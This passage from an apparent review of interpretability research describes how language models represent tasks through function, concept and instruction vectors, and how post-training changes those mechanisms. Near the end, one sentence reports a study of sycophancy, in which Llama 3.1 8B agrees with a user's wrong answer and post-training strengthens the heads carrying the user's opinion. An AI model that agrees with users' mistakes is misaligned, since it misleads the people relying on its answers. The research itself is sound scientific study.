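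In one prompt, the first relation was opposites and the query was "salty". Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the first token of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, after the researchers added an opposites vector from each format.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
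|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The pieces "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", such as *sucré* and *doux*, so the function vector from French prompts produced opposites in French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector led to "sweet" each time.

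The same trade-off appeared across the seven relations. Function vectors had the larger effect when they came from English word pairs, the format of the steering prompts, but often a weaker one when they came from another format, especially multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with the source. In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts also made French translations more likely, and vectors from Spanish prompts did so almost as strongly. These vectors seem to carry a general signal for answering in a foreign language.

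Another test used Spanish prompts that mixed opposites with translations into English. Concept vectors from English prompts made the models more likely to give the opposite in Spanish, such as *muerto* ("dead") for *vivo* ("alive"). The models appear to take the relation from the vector and the language from the prompt.

### What concept vectors cannot do

Concept vectors come close to what claim 2 describes, but they can only strengthen a task that the prompt already contains. Adding a concept vector has almost no effect when the prompt contains only a query word, whereas a function vector can start a task.

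Activation patching supports the same conclusion. Opiełka and colleagues saved attention-head outputs from prompts in one format and inserted them into shuffled prompts in another, testing all six combinations of source and target format. In each combination, the five most influential heads included between one and four of the leading function-vector heads but none of the five leading concept-vector heads.

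The researchers offer two explanations. Concept-vector heads may detect which relation is present and pass this on to the heads that carry it out, or they may be a backup that has little influence in normal use. The experiments do not rule out the second explanation, which would weaken concept vectors as evidence of how a model follows requests.

In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues found that a concept vector can represent the right relation even when the model's answer is wrong. They also found that the vectors become more consistent across formats when the prompt includes more examples, with the largest improvement between one example and two.

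That study also found a limit to the kinds of relation that concept vectors capture. It tested "next" and "previous" in several forms. In one, the model had to continue a familiar list, as in Monday to Tuesday. In another, it saw a row of letters, dots and a star, and had to name the letter before or after the star. Although a person would see the same idea in both, the models' concept vectors grouped by the particular list, or by whether the items were letters or words, rather than by "next" and "previous". The evidence for abstract representations thus covers common relations between word meanings, but not order in general.

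### A study that found little loss between templates

Nadaf (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. He wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks. The templates for opposites included "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What word means the opposite of X?" He extracted a vector from each template and tested it in the other seven. He did this with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, for a total of 4,032 pairings.

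His vectors come from the whole residual stream at the last token. For each template, he took the average over 15 prompts that each contained five examples, and subtracted the average over the same 15 queries without examples:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{examples}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{no examples}]$$

The results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B show how little was lost on most tasks:

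| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Capital cities | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Across the six models, the average loss was between 1.9 and 5.8 percentage points, excluding tasks on which the vectors barely worked. Nadaf reported the best result over many layers and strengths, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is, though this applies to both columns. The loss was no larger when a vector was moved between styles, such as from a plain sentence to something like computer code, than when it was moved within a style.

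Most failures came from weak source templates. In the same Llama model, the vector from "Given the word X, the antonym is" reached 92% in its own template, while the one from "X has the opposite meaning of" reached only 10%. A vector that worked well in its own template usually worked well in the others.

Nadaf also tested whether two vectors for a task need to point in similar directions to be interchangeable. Task identity explained 40 to 58% of the variation in how well vectors transferred. Adding the cosine similarity between the vectors from the two templates explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. In thousands of cases, two vectors were very similar but still transferred badly.

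### How both results can hold

Nadaf's templates all ask the model to continue with a short answer of its own, and none is a multiple-choice question. In the 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for opposites and categories grouped by relation when the prompts were word pairs, even in different languages. The grouping broke down only for multiple choice. Nadaf's templates are therefore well within the range of prompt formats where function vectors are fairly consistent anyway.

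Each of his templates also names the task with a word such as "opposite", "capital" or "plural", so the prompt supplies part of the abstraction. Given "What is the antonym of X?", the model does not need the vector to identify the relation. The vector may only have to encourage a direct, one-word answer. The figures for capital cities fit this reading. With the task named but no examples, the base Llama model gave the right capital 8% of the time, compared with 84% after five examples. Since the task was already named in the prompt, much of what the examples added was probably information about how to reply.

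This cannot fully explain task vectors in general. Todd and colleagues' opposites vector often produced an opposite in a sentence worded to elicit a synonym, so it must have specified the relation. But Nadaf built his vectors differently, so a good test would be to add his vector for one task to a template whose wording specifies another.

The subtraction in his method also matters because the prompts with and without examples use the same template, so much of what is specific to the template should cancel out. Opiełka and colleagues did not subtract anything, so a large component shared by all multiple-choice prompts may explain part of the gap between formats.

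Subtraction can also produce a different kind of vector that stays consistent across prompt formats. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of stories that contrast ideas such as honesty and deception in five prompt formats, then subtracted the average activations for one idea from those for the other. In Qwen3-8B, the vectors from different formats had average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 across 1,036 pairs of ideas. However, these vectors represent what a text is about, and the study did not include multiple-choice prompts.

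Nadaf's analysis of similarity suggests that vectors pointing in different directions can have similar effects, and one of the patching results in *Causality ≠ Invariance* supports this. When Opiełka and colleagues inserted a head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. The vectors for the two formats are nearly orthogonal, yet the multiple-choice output evidently carried something useful about the relation. When they inserted open-ended outputs into multiple-choice prompts, the best head raised the probability by only 0.02. Low similarity alone therefore does not show that two vectors lack a common task. The stronger evidence against a fully abstract function vector is behavioural, since the vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model write a bracket.

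### Reading a task from a vector

If researchers could read a task directly from a vector, they could find out what a model is doing without further experiments. The logit lens, which passes a vector through the model's output layers, sometimes makes this possible. For example, it turned one of Hendel and colleagues' translation vectors into words such as "translate". But Nadaf found the method unreliable. His vectors mostly produced fragments like "deo", "aber" and "aday", even for the past tense, where the vectors worked very well. On average, correct answers to the task made up at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens in any model.

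He then compared steering with the logit lens for all 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 of them, adding a vector produced the right answer more than 10% of the time, even though the logit lens ranked that answer among its top ten tokens in at most 10% of cases at every layer. The contrast was most striking for the base Llama model on capital cities, where the best vector worked 88% of the time and the logit lens peaked at 5.6%. In only three combinations did the reverse happen, with the logit lens showing the answer but steering failing.

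The comparison exaggerates the gap. Nadaf mainly applied the logit lens to runs without the vector, so it shows whether the model was already heading for the answer but not what the vector adds. The scoring also differed, since the logit lens had to identify the first token of the answer, while steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens.

A follow-up test suggests that this difference in scoring matters. After Nadaf added the capitals vector, the logit lens still found the answer at most 7.8% of the time in any layer. In the last layer, though, the logit lens is the model's prediction of the next token. If the model named the right capital in 88% of cases, it probably began most replies with some other token, or with a form of the word that the test did not count.

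Nadaf recovered some of the hidden information with a stronger decoder, a set of small neural networks trained to find the answers in the models' activations. They succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases. Three of the other five involved naming an object's colour. In those, the networks ranked the right colour in their top ten at least 82% of the time, but so did networks trained on shuffled labels, because there are so few colours to choose from. The result also depends on the model. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the colour vector raised the logit lens reading from about 1% to 92%.

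If a task vector decodes into sensible words, they are a useful hint about its task, but a vector that decodes into fragments may still encode a task well. The only dependable way to find out is to add the vector to the model's activations and see what the model does.

### Mappings that one vector cannot carry

Apart from format, there may be a limit on which tasks can fit into a single vector. Dong and colleagues propose that an inserted task vector acts like one example, formed by blending the examples in the original prompt. They worked out the consequences for a simplified transformer with linear attention. In one layer, such a model can answer a query $q$ by calculating $Wq$, where the matrix $W$ comes from the examples $(x_i, y_i)$:

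$$W \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

Each example adds a term to the sum. If a single blended example $(\bar x, \bar y)$ replaces them all, only one term is left, $W \propto \bar y \bar x^\top$. This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of $\bar y$.

The task of swapping the case of a letter shows why this matters. Let $a = (1, 0)$ stand for the lowercase letter and $A = (0, 1)$ for the capital. Two separate examples, one in each direction, give a matrix that exchanges them. Blending the two examples with equal weight first gives $\bar x = \bar y = (1, 1)$ and a different matrix:

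$$W_{\text{separate}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{blended}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The blended matrix turns both letters into $(1, 1)$, an even mixture of lowercase and capital. This output would specify which letter to write but not its case.

No other choice of weights would solve the problem. Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can take $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$. Both outputs are multiples of one vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice must return $x$, so $c^2 = 1$.

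Tests on Llama 7B fit the prediction. A task vector converted lowercase letters to capitals with 91% accuracy and capitals to lowercase with 99%. When the task was to swap the case of any letter, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 100% for a prompt with ten examples. The model often chose the right letter in the wrong case. For switching between singular and plural in both directions, the vector reached 51% and the prompt with examples 76%. The vector did better on two other tasks, as the proof allows. It copied letters correctly 98% of the time, which corresponds to $y = x$, and gave opposites 73% of the time, which plausibly corresponds to $y = -x$. The result for opposites is consistent with Todd and colleagues' argument that no fixed offset can produce them, because reversing a vector means multiplying it by $-1$, not adding an offset to it.

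The theory does not describe real models exactly. A rank-one matrix would give every country the same capital, but real models with a task vector do not do this. A blended example can also help more than an ordinary one. On grammatical tasks, Llama 13B scored 85% with a task vector alone and 56% with one real example. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) points out that the attention each example receives depends on the rest of the prompt, so removing one can change what the others contribute. This complicates any account that treats a vector as a sum of separate examples.

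Since a single task vector may hold too little information, Dong and colleagues inserted a different one at every arrow in a prompt with four examples. This raised accuracy on two-way tasks slightly, from 70.4% with a single vector to 72.5%.

### Representations that appear only when needed

The experiments above take their vectors from the end of a prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) investigated other positions in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They found broadly similar results in Qwen3.

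Their prompts alternated between lines that began with "Q:" and "A:". The researchers saved the residual stream at each of these tokens and inserted it at the matching position in a prompt without examples. Inserting the state from the colon after "A", just before the answer, restored task performance well. States from the other tokens restored almost none of it on most tasks.

Yet once the prompt contained a full example, a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing from any of these tokens, with almost perfect accuracy. It also did well on nine list tasks that shared the same vocabulary, so it was not relying only on words typical of each task. The models seem to encode the task throughout the prompt, but not to form a representation that can trigger it until an answer is due.

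Vectors from the last colon usually improved as the prompt gained examples. The exceptions in Gemma were two tasks, counting the colours or the fruits in a short list. Even after 32 examples, the vector for these tasks recovered less than half the accuracy the model reached with the examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs intermediate steps that the model does not compress into one position.

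Many vectors also covered only part of a longer task. In one test, the model saw lists such as "upper, Greece, artists" and had to give an opposite, a capital city and a French translation ("lower, Athens, artistes"). A vector from the colon could produce the first answer but usually failed on the rest. Inserting it again at the comma before a later answer succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. A vector saved from the matching comma in a prompt with examples produced the next answer 20 to 46% of the time, but failed on any that remained. The model apparently prepares each part of the task shortly before carrying it out.

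This did not happen on every long task. When the model had to apply one operation to a whole list, or repeat the same simple task, a single vector sometimes supported the full answer. In most tests, the researchers changed only one layer and one position at a time, so they could have missed representations spread over several places. But if models handle longer requests the same way, there may be no single vector for "write a story about a frog", and the model would have to renew its representation of the task as it writes.

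The representation of a task can depend on what comes after it. In Gemma 3 27B, the vector for giving an opposite differed slightly when the opposite was the first of several answers, although it led to the same word.

### The version of claim 2 that survives

Claim 2 fails in its strongest form, in which the same internal state appears in every format and also drives the answer. The function vectors that start a task carry information about the expected kind of answer, and the concept vectors, which are more consistent across formats, cannot start a task on their own.

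A narrower version of the claim holds for simple relations between words. Vectors taken from one wording usually work in another if both call for the same kind of answer. A vector from pairs of English and French words should still help a model translate "gutter" after "The French word for gutter is", but in a vocabulary quiz it might make the model produce only a bracket. Models also contain a more abstract representation of some relations, which can be enough to make them do the task when the prompt already suggests it. How much they rely on this representation in ordinary use is unknown.

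## How models represent written instructions

The vectors described so far come almost entirely from examples, but people usually tell a model what they want in words. Claim 3 is that a model uses its representation of a task when it follows a written instruction. The model might use one representation of "give the opposite" for both examples and instructions, or it might handle the two differently.

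### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted Todd and colleagues' method to instructions. The original method looks for attention heads that restore the right answer in a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so the researchers needed other prompts that convey nothing about the task. They used three kinds. For the instruction "Create an opposing term", the replacements included:

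- random tokens, chosen so that the model gives the string about the same probability as the instruction ("Success bearings line example")
- the start of a Wikipedia text of similar length and probability ("Based in Toledo")
- an instruction for a different task ("Provide the plural version")

Comparing an instruction with one for a different task should isolate the attention heads that represent the specific task, since both prompts contain an instruction. Comparing it with random tokens or Wikipedia text, which contain no task, may also pick out heads that respond to any instruction.

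The rest of the procedure is much the same. The researchers patched each head's average output from prompts with real instructions into prompts with a replacement, and measured how much the probability of the right answer increased. The choice of replacement had little effect on which heads ranked highest, so Davidson and colleagues averaged over all three replacements and summed the outputs of the 20 strongest heads. They tested 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 50 simple tasks, mostly from Todd and colleagues. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each model and task.

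Adding the resulting vector to a bare query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. With a real instruction, the two main post-trained models reached 83% and 85%, so the vector reproduced a good part of the instruction's effect. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the representation to be too diffuse for a few heads to capture because people can phrase an instruction in many ways. The vectors had much less effect when the prompt contained shuffled examples.

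### Two partly overlapping sets of heads

Models rely mostly on different attention heads for instructions and for examples. The 20 strongest heads for instructions and the 20 strongest for examples shared only 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and only 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is well above chance. The overlap was the same size in the base and post-trained versions of each model.

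The leading heads for examples also had effects about two to five times as large, on average, as those for instructions in the four main models. Davidson and colleagues infer that models rely heavily on a few heads to recognise a task from examples, but use more of the network to recognise it from an instruction.

They then borrowed an idea from brain imaging, where researchers often use one experiment to locate a region and another to record its activity. They built mixed vectors by finding heads with one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, and averaging those heads' outputs on the other kind. Every mixed vector did worse than vectors that used the same kind of prompt for both steps. The loss was usually smaller when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples than the other way round. Vectors from arbitrary or unimportant heads gave no benefit.

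The heads' causal effects show a similar asymmetry. These are the averages for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Effect in prompts with examples | Effect in prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Heads found with examples | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Heads found with instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

Instruction heads thus have a larger effect on prompts with examples (0.0037) than example heads have on prompts with instructions (0.0019). Davidson and colleagues conclude that the instruction mechanism draws on heads with a minor role in learning from examples, and that learning from examples is the more basic ability. However, the strongest heads already have larger effects in prompts with examples. Relative to the best heads for each kind of prompt, instruction heads achieve 25% of the effect on examples, and example heads achieve 28% of the effect on instructions. In the other three main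 models, example heads clearly achieve the larger share. The figures are therefore better evidence that the mechanisms partly overlap than of which one is more basic.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit must come from the larger size of the addition. Doubling a vector matched the combination less often when the researchers tested it on the other kind of prompt, or added it at the best layer for each model, so size probably does not explain the whole benefit.

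These results count against the strong form of claim 2, that examples and instructions produce one representation, but they do not rule out a shared representation elsewhere. In the heads that both methods found, the outputs for examples and instructions became more alike in later layers. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that their method could have missed a common representation.

### A representation formed before the query

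Function vectors come from the end of the prompt, after the model has processed both the instruction and the query. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) examined the residual stream earlier, at the last token of the instruction, and called it an instruction vector. This token was always a full stop or a colon. The query came after it, so the instruction vector cannot contain anything about the query.

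They studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose developers released versions from before and after each stage of post-training. The eight tasks included two pairs that used the same queries with different instructions. Given an adjective, the model had to state its comparative or its opposite. Given an animal, it had to name its typical colour or say whether it can fly. The other four tasks came from BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, and included counting objects and recognising sarcasm.

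The researchers ran the model on a full prompt and saved the instruction vector at each layer. Then they gave it a prompt containing only a filler token and the query, and replaced the filler's state with the saved vector at one or more layers. They measured the change in the answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the answer is the model's top choice, 1/2 when it is second, and so on.

Patching in the vector modestly raised the right answer's rank, with the largest effects at particular layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, patching the best combinations of three layers raised the reciprocal rank by 0.06 to 0.18 on the four paired tasks. The 0.14 gain for opposites could mean that the answer reached first place in one case out of seven, or that it typically rose to about seventh.

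Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the model processes an instruction before it reaches the query. Li and colleagues studied tasks given through examples and found that only the state just before an answer could restore a task well. The two results are compatible because an early state can improve an answer's rank without being enough for the model to perform the task reliably.

To test whether the vectors reflect meaning, the researchers generated 200 paraphrases of each instruction. A linear probe on the vectors identified the task with over 98% accuracy in both base and post-trained models. This is some evidence for claim 2, but paraphrases of an instruction about opposites probably share words such as "opposite" and "antonym". A probe could identify the task from traces of those words even if the vectors represented nothing more abstract.

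### Layers that work together

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also report that instruction vectors are superadditive, meaning that patching two layers together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that patching layer 3 raises the answer's reciprocal rank by 0.01, and patching layer 7 also raises it by 0.01. If patching both raises it by 0.05, the layers reinforce each other:

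$$f(x_3 \cup x_7) > f(x_3) + f(x_7)$$

Methods that test one component at a time, such as the search for function-vector heads, could miss a component that matters only in combination with another.

On the animal and adjective tasks, some pairs of layers had a larger average effect than either layer alone. The statistical test is less convincing. For each pair, the researchers recorded the share of 100 samples in which the inequality held. The published test statistics match a comparison of this share with 50, which makes every result appear overwhelmingly significant because a share cannot exceed 1. These statistics imply that the inequality held in about 88% of samples for one leading pair of layers on opposites, 62% for a pair on whether animals can fly, and only 8% for a pair on a task about implied answers. Superadditivity therefore seems to be real on some tasks and absent on others.

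### Tracing paths to the answer

Because the layers might interact, Bigoulaeva and colleagues wanted to see how the model uses an instruction vector without changing any components. Their method treats the model as a set of linear maps that hold only for the current prompt.

The main obstacle is the MLP, which contains a non-linear step. In a simple version, this step (called ReLU) keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so it turns $(3, -2)$ into $(3, 0)$. For this particular input, multiplying by a matrix $D$ has the same effect:

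$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so} \quad W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x) = W_2 D W_1 x$$

The researchers replaced the rescaling steps in a similar way and held the attention weights at their current values. The model's output then becomes a sum over paths. Each path starts at one input token, passes through or around the components of each layer, and ends at the output. Multiplying the matrices along a path $P$ shows how much it adds to the score of every possible next token:

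$$\text{scores from token } i = W_U\, P\, W_E\, t_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the input token, $W_E$ turns it into a vector, and $W_U$ is the output layer.

The researchers could not check every path, because there are far too many, so they followed each attention head only to the token it attended to most, and later to the top two or three. They kept a path if it placed the right answer among its 100 highest-scoring tokens. Memory limits confined this analysis to the smaller models.

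The number of useful paths generally peaked at the last token of the instruction. If useful paths were spread at random, their number should fall steadily through the prompt, because earlier tokens have more possible routes to the output. The main exception was the instruction "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." There, the number peaked at the first full stop, where the instruction is complete except for the answer format.

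The researchers then compared the heads along these paths. At the last instruction token, different tasks used nearly the same heads in the first layers and more varied heads in later layers. This is the basis for calling instruction vectors circuit selectors. On this account, shared early components build a representation of the task, and that representation determines which later components process the query.

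Different instructions require different answers to the same query, and the method keeps only paths that favour the right answer, so some of the later heads may differ only because they help produce different words. A stronger test would be to intervene by replacing one task's instruction vector with another's, then check whether the later paths switch too.

### Instructions that govern a whole answer

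Most of these tasks need an answer of only a word or two, but an ordinary instruction often applies to an entire response. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) studied such instructions, for example "answer in lowercase" or "use at most three sentences". They used four post-trained models and IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether a response follows the instructions.

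To build a vector, they ran the model on many requests, each with and without an instruction. For example, they gave it "List some facts about Lionel Messi" both alone and with an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format. They took the difference in the residual stream at the last token between the two versions and averaged it over the requests, much as Nadaf did for prompts with and without examples. They then scaled the vector and added it at one layer and every token position while the model answered a new request.

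When the request contained no format instruction, adding the vector raised compliance with the intended format from about 10% to about 30%. Written instructions alone achieved 60 to 90% compliance, and adding the vector as well improved compliance in two of the four models. Increasing the strength of a vector for brevity shortened the plot of an invented film from 324 words to 23. An instruction to finish with a particular sentence was harder to capture, because the sentence changed from request to request and the averaged vector could not preserve it.

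Stolfo and colleagues built vectors from instructions to avoid a word, such as "ensure the word does not appear in the answer", and found that adding them made the word more likely to appear. To suppress a word, they had to subtract the vector for including it. The vector extracted from "do not mention X" evidently represented X more strongly than it represented the prohibition. A model that obeys the written instruction must therefore use something this vector leaves out, perhaps by continuing to attend to the words "do not".

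### What changes during post-training

Davidson and colleagues compared four versions of OLMo-2 7B. Function vectors from examples worked in all four. Function vectors from instructions worked less well in the base model, but improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimisation. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

They take this as evidence that following instructions requires post-training, while learning from examples does not. The accuracy of the models without any added vectors complicates that conclusion:

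| Model | Bare query | Written instruction | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 12.8% | 58.2% | 74.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, post-trained | 6.9% | 77.2% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 12.8% | 76.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 7.7% | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B, base | 16.9% | 82.4% | 72.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B, post-trained | 14.7% | 83.6% | 77.4% |

The OLMo-2 base model was almost as accurate with a written instruction as the final version. The comparison somewhat favors base models, because the researchers chose the five instructions that worked best for each model. Even so, post-training made the function vectors more effective without making this model much better at the tasks. Post-training may have gathered information already present in the model into a form that the method can capture.

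Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that a base model builds the same instruction vectors as a post-trained one, and that post-training lets those vectors select later circuits. Their evidence that the vectors are the same is fairly good. In the 1-billion-parameter models, patching in the vector helped the base model about as much as the post-trained ones on most of the paired tasks, and more on judging whether animals can fly. But in the 7-billion-parameter models, it helped the post-trained versions more.

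The evidence for the second part is weaker. The table below compares the heads that the smaller models use for comparatives and for opposites. A value of 1 means a model used the same heads for both tasks, and 0 means the two tasks had no heads in common.

| Model | Tokens followed per head | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
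| After preference optimisation | 1 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Base | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| After preference optimisation | 2 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

In layers 6 to 9, the post-trained models used more distinct heads for the two tasks, as the theory predicts. In the last layers, the pattern depends on how many tokens the researchers followed. With two tokens, the base model separated the tasks most. The base model seems to select circuits to some extent, and post-training may make it more selective in the middle layers.

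Moving vectors from one model to another tests this more directly. When Davidson and colleagues added function vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models, accuracy rose substantially in three of them, almost to the level the vectors achieved in the post-trained models. The Llama 3.2 models, which their developers trained partly to imitate larger models, improved little or got slightly worse. Stolfo and colleagues had similar success with format instructions. In the smaller of two Gemma 2 base models, vectors from the post-trained version worked better than the base model's own.

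A base model can therefore often act on a good task vector, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only post-training enables such vectors to control later processing. But Davidson and colleagues' vectors act at the end of the prompt, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues' vectors form at the end of the instruction. Post-training may mainly help the model carry what it has extracted from the instruction forward to the end of the prompt, where it begins its answer.

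### Base models that have already seen instructions

Some developers include instruction data in pretraining, so the label "base model" can be misleading. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) compared seven pairs of base and post-trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, a wider range than in the other studies. Xu extracted a direction for explaining things by analogy and added it when the models were asked for literal explanations. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for their analogies, fluency and relevance.

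The direction existed in every base model, but its usefulness varied. Gemma 2's developers kept instruction data out of pretraining, and with the vector, the 9-billion-parameter base model scored at best 1.36, compared with 3.90 for the post-trained version. Qwen 2.5's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and the 14-billion-parameter base model scored 3.05, compared with 3.14 for the post-trained version. Llama 3.1 8B fell in between, with 2.35 for the base model and 3.12 for the post-trained version.

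Xu concludes that exposure to instructions gradually connects an existing direction to behaviour. The scores cannot fully establish this, because the Gemma base models barely answered questions and would have scored badly with any vector. Xu also measures how much a vector shifts the model's predictions, which does not depend on answering well. But Xu interprets small shifts inconsistently, as a sign that the connection is missing in Gemma's base models and that it exists in the largest Qwen model.

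*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in models that choose between external tools. A base model with 270 million parameters had more tool-specific features than its post-trained version, yet steering it was ineffective. In the post-trained models, the steering directions pointed 1.5 to 1.9 times more strongly towards the token that names the tool.

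### Moving trained weights into a base model

Activation patching shows where a signal has an effect, which may be far from the weights that post-training changed to produce it. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for those weights by copying small parts of a post-trained model into its base model. They used three pairs of Llama models (3, 8 and 13 billion parameters) and six IFEval instructions, such as writing everything in capitals or using no commas.

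Their measure starts with a vector for the instruction, built much as Stolfo and colleagues built theirs. They calculated how closely the model's internal state matched this vector before and after they copied in the weights of a component $c$:

$$E(c) = \frac{\text{match with } c \text{ copied} - \text{match in base model}}{\text{match in post-trained model} - \text{match in base model}}$$

Suppose the match is 0.2 in the base model and 0.6 in the post-trained one. If copying a component raises the match from 0.2 to 0.3, that component closes a quarter of the gap.

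The results suggest that the model follows an instruction in three stages. Neurons in the MLPs of early layers produce a signal from the instruction, attention heads in the middle layers gather it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text. Disabling a few of the middle heads severely damaged the model's ability to write in capitals, but restoring those heads alone recovered much less of it than restoring the early neurons did. The same few heads attended more to the words of the instruction in the post-trained model than in the base model.

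Disabling components while the written instruction is still in the prompt is close to the test that claim 3 requires. It shows that the model depends on these components to follow the instruction, but not that they represent only the task, since damage to a general pathway could have the same effect. A fuller test would leave the instruction in place and swap in the representation of another task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues patched their vectors only into prompts that contained no instruction, but their paired instructions would suit this test.

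Sun and colleagues also chose their six instructions because the other IFEval tasks produced vectors too weak to analyse. The three stages may therefore apply only to the instructions that models represent most compactly.

### Meaning from pretraining, connection from post-training

Together, the studies favour a modest version of the popular view that pretraining supplies the meaning of instructions and fine-tuning connects it to behaviour. Base models distinguish between instructions, often follow simple ones, and respond to vectors taken from their post-trained versions. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for tasks given through examples. In Qwen3-4B, the attention heads that read the examples' labels kept their role after post-training. The influence of these heads and the influence of the label words' usual meanings both grew about two and a half times,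 so the balance between them stayed almost the same.

If the view is right, it helps explain InstructGPT's French story. Fine-tuning would only have needed to strengthen a general tendency to treat requests as tasks, and that would have helped with every task the model already understood.

However, the connection may be less general than this explanation requires. When Sun and colleagues restored the early neurons for one instruction, the model usually improved most on that instruction and less on the other five. The leading components also overlapped little between instructions. Post-training appears to have produced the same overall structure for each instruction but with partly different components, so it may never have connected some instructions properly.

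If base models already represent what instructions mean, those representations alone are weak evidence of learned intent. The connections that post-training strengthened are more informative, but they may not all serve the instructor's meaning. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B comes to agree with a user's wrong answer. The mechanism already existed in the base model. Post-training barely changed the heads that retrieve the right answer, but it more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest heads that carry the user's stated opinion, from 0.051 to 0.116.

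## Concepts shared between human languages

Translation is a better test than paraphrase of whether a model represents meaning, because it removes most of the shared wording that paraphrases often keep. A model receives "flower", *fleur* and 花 as different tokens, so if all three lead to the same internal state, shared wording can't be the reason. The test is weaker for related languages, which have many words in common. Training data also includes dictionaries and translated texts that put the three words side by side. These texts could explain how a model learned a shared representation, but they aren't evidence that it lacks one.

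### English in the middle layers

Llama 2's training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, yet the model can answer in Chinese. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested whether it does so by way of English. One of their prompts listed four French words with their Chinese translations and ended with *fleur*. They applied the logit lens at the last token to see which word was most probable at each layer. For the main tests, they chose 139 Chinese words that, like their English translations, are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so they could read both probabilities directly.

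The largest model has 80 layers. In the first 40, neither "flower" nor 花 had any noticeable probability. From layer 41 to layer 70 the English word was more likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The same pattern appeared in the smaller models and in a task where the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. In most languages the English word came first even when the model only had to repeat a word, except in Chinese, where the right word rose alongside the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that English shows up less strongly in the intermediate layers when a language has its own tokens for whole words, which was true of all the chosen Chinese words but only 13% of the Russian ones.

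One reading is that the model translates into English, works out the answer there and translates it back. The other is that the middle layers hold a concept that belongs to no language but lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. An invented example shows how the logit lens could give the same result in the second case. Let the first number in each vector stand for language (English negative, Chinese positive) and the second for how strongly the vector expresses the idea of a flower:

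$$\text{flower} = (-0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad \text{花} = (0.8,\ 0.6), \qquad h = (0,\ 1)$$
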